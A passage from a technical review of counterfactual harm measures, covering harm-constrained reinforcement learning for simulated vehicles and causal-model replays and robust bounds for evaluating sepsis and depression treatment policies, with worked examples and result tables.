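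*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) extends the approach of Richens and colleagues to sequences of driving decisions. Ordinary constrained learning keeps raising the penalty for violating a safety limit until the violations stop. If a vehicle starts so close to a wall that it cannot avoid a collision, the penalty keeps growing and destabilises learning. Engineers usually avoid this by starting every training run in an easy position, but the vehicle then gets little practice near the edge of what is safe.

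Vaskov and colleagues instead let vehicles start anywhere and compare the learner with a default safe policy. Suppose the default policy brakes as hard as possible and the vehicle still hits a wall at 3 metres per second. The learner's harm is then zero if it also hits the wall at 3, and 2 if it hits the wall at 5.

Let G be the worst violation from the current state onwards, with later violations discounted. A positive G means that the vehicle breaks the limit. The paper compares four kinds of constraint:

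| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | average G(learner) ≤ 0 |
| Average over starting states | average G(learner) ≤ average of max{0, G(default)} |
| Average at each state | average G(learner) ≤ max{0, average G(default)}, at each state the learner visits |
| Counterfactual harm | average of max{0, G(learner) − max{0, G(default)}} = 0, at each state the learner visits |

The second constraint allows safer driving from some starting positions to make up for avoidable crashes from others. The third rules this out but still averages over chance events. Suppose a road is equally likely to be dry or icy. The learner has a violation of 2 on a dry road and 0 on an icy one, and the default has the reverse. Both average 1, so the third constraint is met. But the harm is 2 on the dry road and 0 on the icy one, for an average of 1, so the fourth constraint is not met.

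The third and fourth constraints also cover a longer period than the per-decision harm of Li and colleagues. From each state the learner reaches, they compare everything that follows under the learner with everything that would follow if the default took over. At the starting state, they compare the entire course under the learner with the entire course under the default.

### The same road for both policies

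To calculate harm, the engineer has to know how the default policy would have done under the same conditions. In the simulator, the current state, the action and a set of random inputs, such as road friction, fully determine the next state. The simulator stores these inputs while the learner drives, then returns to each state the learner visited and runs the default policy from there with the same inputs. Each run lasts only four or five steps, and a learned estimate accounts for the default's later violations.

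The coupling is therefore part of the simulator's design. A coupling is easy to defend for friction, since a road is equally slippery whichever policy controls the car, but harder to defend for abstract noise, because programmers can often write the same random behaviour in several ways that imply different couplings. When nobody has recorded the random inputs, as with hospital patients, an analyst has to infer them from what happened.

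### Results for a rover and a tractor-trailer

In the first task, a rover drives through a U-shaped corridor with uncertain friction, and the default is to brake as hard as possible while steering towards the centre. In the second, a tractor parks a trailer of unknown wheelbase, and the default is to brake hard and keep the wheels at their current angle. The limit in this task accounts for collision energy as well as distance to obstacles. The default can't avoid violating the limit from half of the rover's starting states and 22% of the tractor's.

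Vaskov and colleagues tested each learned policy from 20,000 starting states. "Safe" in the table is the share of starts where the learned policy avoided a violation, among those where the default would have avoided one. "Harm" is the probability that the learned policy caused a violation or made one worse. Most constraints have one version that limits the size of the violation or harm and another that limits its probability.

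| Constraint | Rover: safe | Rover: harm | Trailer: safe | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct behaviour specification (earlier method) | 96% | 6% | 93% | 18% |
| Instantaneous constraints (earlier method) | 93% | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| Ordinary, size | 93% | 10% | 91% | 18% |
| Ordinary, probability | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| Average over starting states, size | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Average over starting states, probability | 97% | 4% | 93% | 19% |
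| Average at each state, size | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Average at each state, probability | 98% | 3% | 93% | 18% |
| Counterfactual harm, size | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Counterfactual harm, probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

In each task, a version of the harm constraint had the lowest harm and the highest success rate. Success means reaching the goal safely from a start where the default policy would have been safe, and the rate was 99% for the rover and 93% for the tractor. In the trailer task, the version that limits the size of harm also had the fewest and least severe violations overall.

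The fifth row shows that satisfying a constraint on an average does not guarantee safety in each case. According to Vaskov and colleagues, this policy satisfied its constraint. In the trailer task, however, it broke the safety limit in a fifth of the starts from which simple braking would have been safe.

The harm constraint performed less consistently than its two best results suggest. The version that did best with the rover caused more harm in the trailer task than an ordinary constraint (17% against 16%), and the version that did best with the trailer only equalled that ordinary constraint with the rover. Vaskov and colleagues attribute the first result to the collision-energy limit. Zero harm there can require braking at exactly the maximum, which a partly random policy rarely does. An engineer with a new task would not know in advance which version to use. The table also doesn't report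 the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a percentage point or two may be chance. The constraint requires zero harm, but even the best policies caused some in 2% and 11% of starts.

Simulating the default policy added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor. Vaskov and colleagues warn that the increase could be much larger if the simulator is slow or the comparison runs for many steps. They plan to study settings with several vehicles and learned default policies.

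Li and colleagues' HIV method, published two years later, doesn't need a simulator. Its penalty has the same form as one Richens and colleagues had sketched for repeated treatment decisions.

### A safe default or the policy in use

A default policy is convenient because the engineer knows exactly what it does and can simulate it from any state. It also guarantees that some policy meets the harm constraint, since the default causes no harm compared with itself. A vehicle that brakes and stays stopped would also meet the constraint, so a useful policy depends on the reward for reaching the goal.

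A safe default can be a higher or lower standard than the observed policy. If the observed drivers are reckless, a learned policy that crashes only where they would have crashed does no harm compared with them, but it may cause considerable harm compared with a default of careful braking.

The reverse can happen when the drivers are skilled. Suppose a freight yard replaces its experienced drivers with a learned policy, and a tractor is heading for a parked car. A driver would have steered around it. The default policy, which brakes hard with the steering held fixed, would hit the car at 3 metres per second. The learned policy brakes while turning and hits it at 1 metre per second. This does less damage than the default, so the harm constraint does not penalise it. But the learned policy has harmed the car's owner relative to the observed policy, under which the car would be undamaged. Vaskov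 and colleagues do allow a default that imitates recorded behaviour. If the yard trained such a default on its own drivers and the imitation was good, the collision would count as harm.

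## Sepsis care: comparing whole courses of treatment for the same patient

Hospitals, unlike vehicle simulators, have no record of the random inputs, so an analyst has to infer them to replay a patient's treatment under a different policy. A common test case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat by making a series of decisions.

Write U for all the chance factors in a patient's course, including how her body responds at each step and any randomness in the choice of treatment. Together, U and a policy determine the whole course and its total outcome, G(policy, U). A new policy does whole-course harm to a patient if

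G(new policy, U) < G(observed policy, U),

with the same U on both sides. The harm rate and harm size keep their earlier definitions, with these totals as the outcomes. Because the comparison follows each policy into the states it leads to, it includes the later losses that per-decision harm can miss.

### Looking back and looking ahead

A doctor reviewing a chart asks about a patient whose treatment is over. The patient's total under the observed policy is on record, and only the total under the new policy is unknown. Many values of U could have produced the same record, so the answer is a probability:

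retrospective harm = Pr(G(new policy, U) < recorded total, given the record).

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a policy is concerned with future patients, whose totals under both policies are unknown. The prospective harm rate is the share of these patients who would do worse under the new policy than under the old one. If the recorded patients are typical of future ones, this rate is the average of the retrospective probabilities of harm over all the records, including those of patients who died. If death is the worst possible total, the retrospective probability of harm is zero for patients who died, and leaving them out would make the policy look more harmful than it is.

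Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, ask retrospectively whether a learned policy would have caused the deaths of patients who survived under their doctors' care. They give a way to replay courses of treatment but do not report a harm rate. The three later papers discussed below do not report one either, and use replays mainly to look for better courses.

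### Replaying one step

Oberst and Sontag start with a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The analyst has estimated the probability of each next state given the current state and action. To replay a step of one patient's treatment, she also needs a structural causal model, in which the current state, the action and a noise term fully determine the next state.

Their Gumbel-max model works as follows:

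1. For each possible next state, take the logarithm of its probability and add a random number from the Gumbel distribution. (To get such a number, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculate −log(−log u).) The sum is that state's score.
2. The patient moves to the state with the highest score. This rule selects each state with exactly the right probability.
3. To infer the noise behind a recorded step, draw many sets of noise and keep those that give the recorded state the highest score.
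4. To replay the step, keep the noise, substitute the probabilities for the new action and see which state now has the highest score.

Suppose a patient received treatment A and recovered, and the new policy would have chosen treatment B. The probabilities below are invented, and the noise values are one possible set that fits the patient's record.

| | Died | Still ill | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
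| Probability with A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Probability with B | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Noise | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Score with A | −0.11 | −1.00 | **0.01** |
| Score with B | **0.30** | −2.10 | 0.19 |

With this noise, the patient only just recovers on A and would have died on B. Most of the noise values that fit her record give a clearer result. Averaged over all the values that fit, she would have had a 95% chance of recovering on B and a 5% chance of dying.

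The same calculation for patients with the other two outcomes gives the full coupling, as shares of all patients:

| Outcome with A | Would die with B | Would still be ill with B | Would recover with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Still ill | 7.6% | 10% | 12.4% | 30% |
| Recovered | 2.4% | 0% | 47.6% | 50% |
| Total | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |

According to this model, moving everyone from A to B would harm 10% of patients and benefit 12.4%.

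### From one step to a whole course

To replay a whole course, the analyst infers separate noise for each step and starts each step from the state the previous replayed step reached. As long as the new policy chooses the recorded actions, the replay is identical to the record, because the same state, action and noise always give the same result. The two courses can diverge once the new policy chooses a different action. After that, even the recorded action may lead to a different result, since the patient may be in a different state. If her replayed state later matches the recorded state at the same step, and the new policy chooses the recorded actions from then on, the courses coincide again.

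Oberst and Sontag prove that the average total over all replays equals the new policy's expected total, so every causal model with the same transition probabilities gives the same average difference between the two policies. The harm depends on how that difference is divided among patients, which varies from model to model.

### A simulated sepsis ward

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on simulated patients whose four vital signs were heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, the policy could switch antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation on or off. A patient died if at least three vital signs were abnormal at once. Patients were discharged if all four were normal and all treatment had stopped. The total reward was 1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 if neither happened within 20 steps. One in five patients had diabetes, which made their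 glucose less stable.

The observed policy was close to the best possible. Oberst and Sontag calculated the best policy with full knowledge of the simulator, then had it take a random alternative action 5% of the time. They generated 1,000 patient records and removed glucose and diabetes from them. They estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining data and learned the policy that was best according to those estimates. They expected the learned policy to be worse than the observed one because it was learned without glucose and diabetes.

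Two standard methods estimated that the learned policy would have a better average outcome than the observed policy. One reweighted the recorded courses of treatment, and the other simulated new patients from the estimated probabilities. But when Oberst and Sontag ran the learned policy in the real simulator, its average outcome was worse than the observed policy's, so it must have harmed some patients.

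The replays' average was just as optimistic, because they used the same wrong probabilities. But the replays also showed which patients the apparent gain came from. Oberst and Sontag replayed each course five times and sorted patients by their recorded outcome and their most common replayed outcome. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the learned policy.

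A doctor can check such a claim against the patient's chart. In Oberst and Sontag's example, the patient's glucose was dangerously low at several points where the learned policy would have stopped treatment, yet all five replays ended in discharge. The model had been trained on records without glucose, so it predicted that patients whose other three vital signs were normal would usually go home once treatment stopped.

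The same sorting groups together patients who were discharged but would probably have died under the learned policy. According to the model, these are cases of retrospective harm, but Oberst and Sontag examine the supposed beneficiaries instead. The size of this group would be a poor estimate of the harm rate, because the sorting uses only each patient's most common replayed outcome. In the example of treatments A and B, that outcome is death for those who died and recovery for everyone else, so nobody would be classed as harmed, although the harm rate under the model is 10%.

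### The best course with a few changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the same causal model to find the course of treatment that would have gone best for the patient while differing from the recorded one in at most k actions. Their algorithm includes the number of changes made so far in the patient's state and works backwards from the last step, choosing between the recorded action and the best change at each step.

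They applied it to 73 patients in a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each patient had between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme, chosen from 11. With up to three changes of theme, most patients would have improved only slightly, but a fifth would have had a total more than 3% better. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%, mostly from replacing sessions on restructuring negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial considered this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

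This search can't measure harm. Repeating the recorded actions is always allowed, so the best alternative is never worse on average than the record. The search also uses information about the patient's luck, inferred from the record, that no clinician could have had at the time. To measure harm, an analyst has to replay a policy that was fixed in advance, and include the patients who would have done worse under it.

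Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their results "crucially depends" on the causal model.

### One set of probabilities, several causal models

A simpler way to generate the outcomes of treatments A and B is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into three segments for each treatment, one per outcome, with lengths equal to the outcomes' probabilities. The same random number between 0 and 1 then selects the outcome of each treatment. If the segments are in the order died, still ill, recovered for both treatments, everyone who recovers on A also recovers on B. If the order is still ill, recovered, died, 20% of those who recover on A would die on B. Under the Gumbel-max model, 5% would. All three models reproduce the probabilities for both treatments exactly, so no data on those treatments can show which is right.

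Oberst and Sontag prefer the Gumbel-max model because some of the alternatives have odd implications. In one of their examples, a patient's replayed state changes to one that the new action has made less likely, although her recorded state is as likely as before. They rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows a change from the recorded outcome to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor. Relative to A, treatment B multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.2, of death by 1.5 and of still being ill by one-third. Someone who recovered on A might therefore have died on B but could not still have been ill. A doctor would find this strange, because the condition uses only the probabilities and ignores that being ill is closer to recovery than death is.

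Counterfactual stability also tends to rule out harm by assumption, which is a more serious problem for measuring it. Oberst and Sontag prove that when only two outcomes are possible, the condition implies that a treatment with the better average outcome harms nobody. For Mueller and Pearl's drug, the Gumbel-max model would give a harm rate of zero in both sexes, although the drug kills 21% of men. For treatments A and B, the model's harm rate of 10% is the lowest that any coupling allows, because the death rate is 10 percentage points higher on B than on A. The highest is 40%, which would occur if everyone who failed to recover on B would have recovered on A.

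### Bounds over all compatible models

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid choosing one causal model. They represent each possible value of the noise as a list giving the next state for every state and action. A causal model assigns a probability to each list. Three states and two actions produce 729 lists, and the number grows exponentially, so searching over all models directly soon becomes impractical. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same answer as that search.

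Suppose the recorded transition had probability q, and a different state or action would lead to some next state with probability r. With no further assumptions, the probability of reaching that next state in the replay is between

max{0, (r − (1 − q))/q} and min{1, r/q}.

These are Fréchet bounds again, restricted to patients with the recorded outcome. For the patient who recovered on A, q is 50% and r for death on B is 30%, so her probability of dying on B is between 0 and 60%.

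Lally and colleagues narrow such ranges by adding two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that did happen can't be less likely in the replay than it would be for patients in general, and one that could have happened but didn't can't be more likely. The patient who recovered could have died on A but did not, so her probability of dying on B can't exceed the general figure of 30%.

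| Assumptions | Probability that she would have died on B |
|---|---|
| None | 0–60% |
| Counterfactual stability | 0–60% |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0–30% |
| Gumbel-max model | 5% |

Lally and colleagues justify monotonicity with a small example. A system moves from its first state to one of three states with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and it was recorded moving to the second. If it had started elsewhere, it would have gone to the first state with probability 40% or the third with probability 60%. The record gives no information about which of these two was more likely, because both were equally likely at the recorded step and neither occurred. The Gumbel-max model still changes the probabilities to 35% and 65%, whereas with both assumptions they stay at 40% and 60%.

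That is a reasonable argument when the record is uninformative, but both assumptions also limit how much harm an analyst can find, because they make patients who did well under the observed policy more likely to do well under the new one. The men in Mueller and Pearl's example violate both assumptions. None of those who would survive without the drug would survive with it, whereas monotonicity requires at least 49% of them to survive with it and stability requires all of them to.

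Lally and colleagues say that analysts can drop the assumptions if they don't suit the problem, and their experiments suggest that dropping them usually makes little difference. The table gives the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on a transition, excluding transitions whose upper bound is zero.

| Task | Both assumptions | Stability only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid, 90% reliable moves | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
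| Crossing a grid, 40% reliable moves | 0.552 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Sepsis | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 0.307 | 0.353 | 0.359 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

An analyst who wants an upper limit on harm should probably use the last column. But a few transitions can matter a great deal while barely affecting the averages. In the aircraft task, removing both assumptions lowered the worst-case total from −104 to −187 but hardly changed the average width.

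### How the bounds widen over a course

Uncertainty about single transitions accumulates. The bounds have no width until the new policy departs from the record, but after that each step has its own noise, so the worst-case probabilities multiply. Suppose a patient's chance of staying on a good course is between 86% and 100% at every step, a range about as wide as the average in the sepsis task. After five steps, her chance of still being on it is between 47% and 100%. The lower bound falls to 22% after ten steps and 5% after twenty. Actual widths vary from step to step, and a patient who falls behind may recover, but the example explains why Lally and colleagues worry that loose bounds "can quickly compound".

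A policy that differs from the recorded treatment only late in its course, or only once, has narrower bounds than one that treats patients differently from the start. The comparison is therefore most informative for small changes to current practice.

Lally and colleagues use the bounds to choose actions. Given a recorded course, their algorithm finds the policy with the highest expected total reward under the least favourable transition probabilities within the bounds. They compared this robust policy with the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded courses in each of five tasks. In their version of the sepsis task, which gives rewards between −1,000 and 1,000 at each step, the average worst-case total was 1,660 for the robust policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. The robust policy also scored higher in the other four tasks. It had to score higher, because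 it maximises the quantity that the test measures, but the size of the gap in the sepsis task shows that a course which looks good under the Gumbel-max model can be much worse under other models that fit the same probabilities.

Results for single courses come closer to measuring individual harm. In one recorded course across the less reliable grid, the agent narrowly avoided a fire. The robust policy mostly kept to the recorded actions because no others could be guaranteed to do better. Its lowest total reward in the sampled replays was 14, while the Gumbel-max policy's was −598. For a recorded sepsis patient who died, however, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust policy.

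### From bounds on transitions to bounds on harm

The robust policy controls only an expected total, but an analyst could use the same bounds to limit retrospective harm. She would add the patient's running total to the state, then work backwards from the last step to calculate the highest probability that the new policy's total ends up below the recorded one. This calculation would replace the one for the lowest expected total.

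Averaging these limits over all records gives an upper limit on the prospective harm rate, but it can be higher than the true maximum. In the example of treatments A and B, up to 80% of the patients who recovered on A and all of those who were still ill could have done worse on B. These groups are 50% and 30% of patients, so the average is 50% × 80% + 30% × 100% = 70%. The true maximum is 40%. The average is too high because it counts some deaths on B twice, once for each group. A tighter limit requires a single causal model for all the records, which makes the calculation harder.

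### Adding the error from limited data

The bounds so far treat the transition probabilities as known. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extended the bounds to transition probabilities estimated from records. They first calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values at once with a probability of, say, 90%. They then find the lowest and highest replay probabilities over all transition probabilities in the intervals and all causal models compatible with them. The resulting bounds hold with at least 90% probability.

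The grid task with reliable moves shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes. The policy's true expected total is 333, and the table gives the average bounds on its replayed total over 100 recorded courses:

| Simulated courses used for estimation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
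| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data can remove the difference in width between the first row and the last. The remaining width of 138 comes from the unknown causal model, and more records won't reduce it. With the less reliable moves, this remaining width is 294, for a policy whose true expected total is −40. Few hospitals have even 10,000 comparable courses of treatment, so the width due to limited data would often be larger in practice than in this table.

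The October paper also looks for the fewest changes to a recorded course that would guarantee an expected total above a threshold. In one course that ended in the fire, changing a single action avoided the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal in over 60% of replays took two changes. Policies based on the Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. For one sepsis patient who did badly, mortality in the replays fell as the algorithm was allowed more changes.

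Lally and colleagues mention that the search also works in reverse. For a course that went well, it can find the fewest changes that would have pushed the expected total below the threshold under every compatible model. A hospital could check whether a new policy would make those changes. If it would, the patient was probably lucky to have been treated under the old one. The reverse search finds harmful alternatives but does not measure how often a particular policy would choose them.

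These confidence levels would not have prevented the mistake in the simulated sepsis ward. The bounds allow for chance errors in the estimated probabilities and for any causal model that fits them, but they assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. In that ward, the observed policy had used glucose and diabetes, which the records omitted. Lally and colleagues leave such hidden factors to future work.
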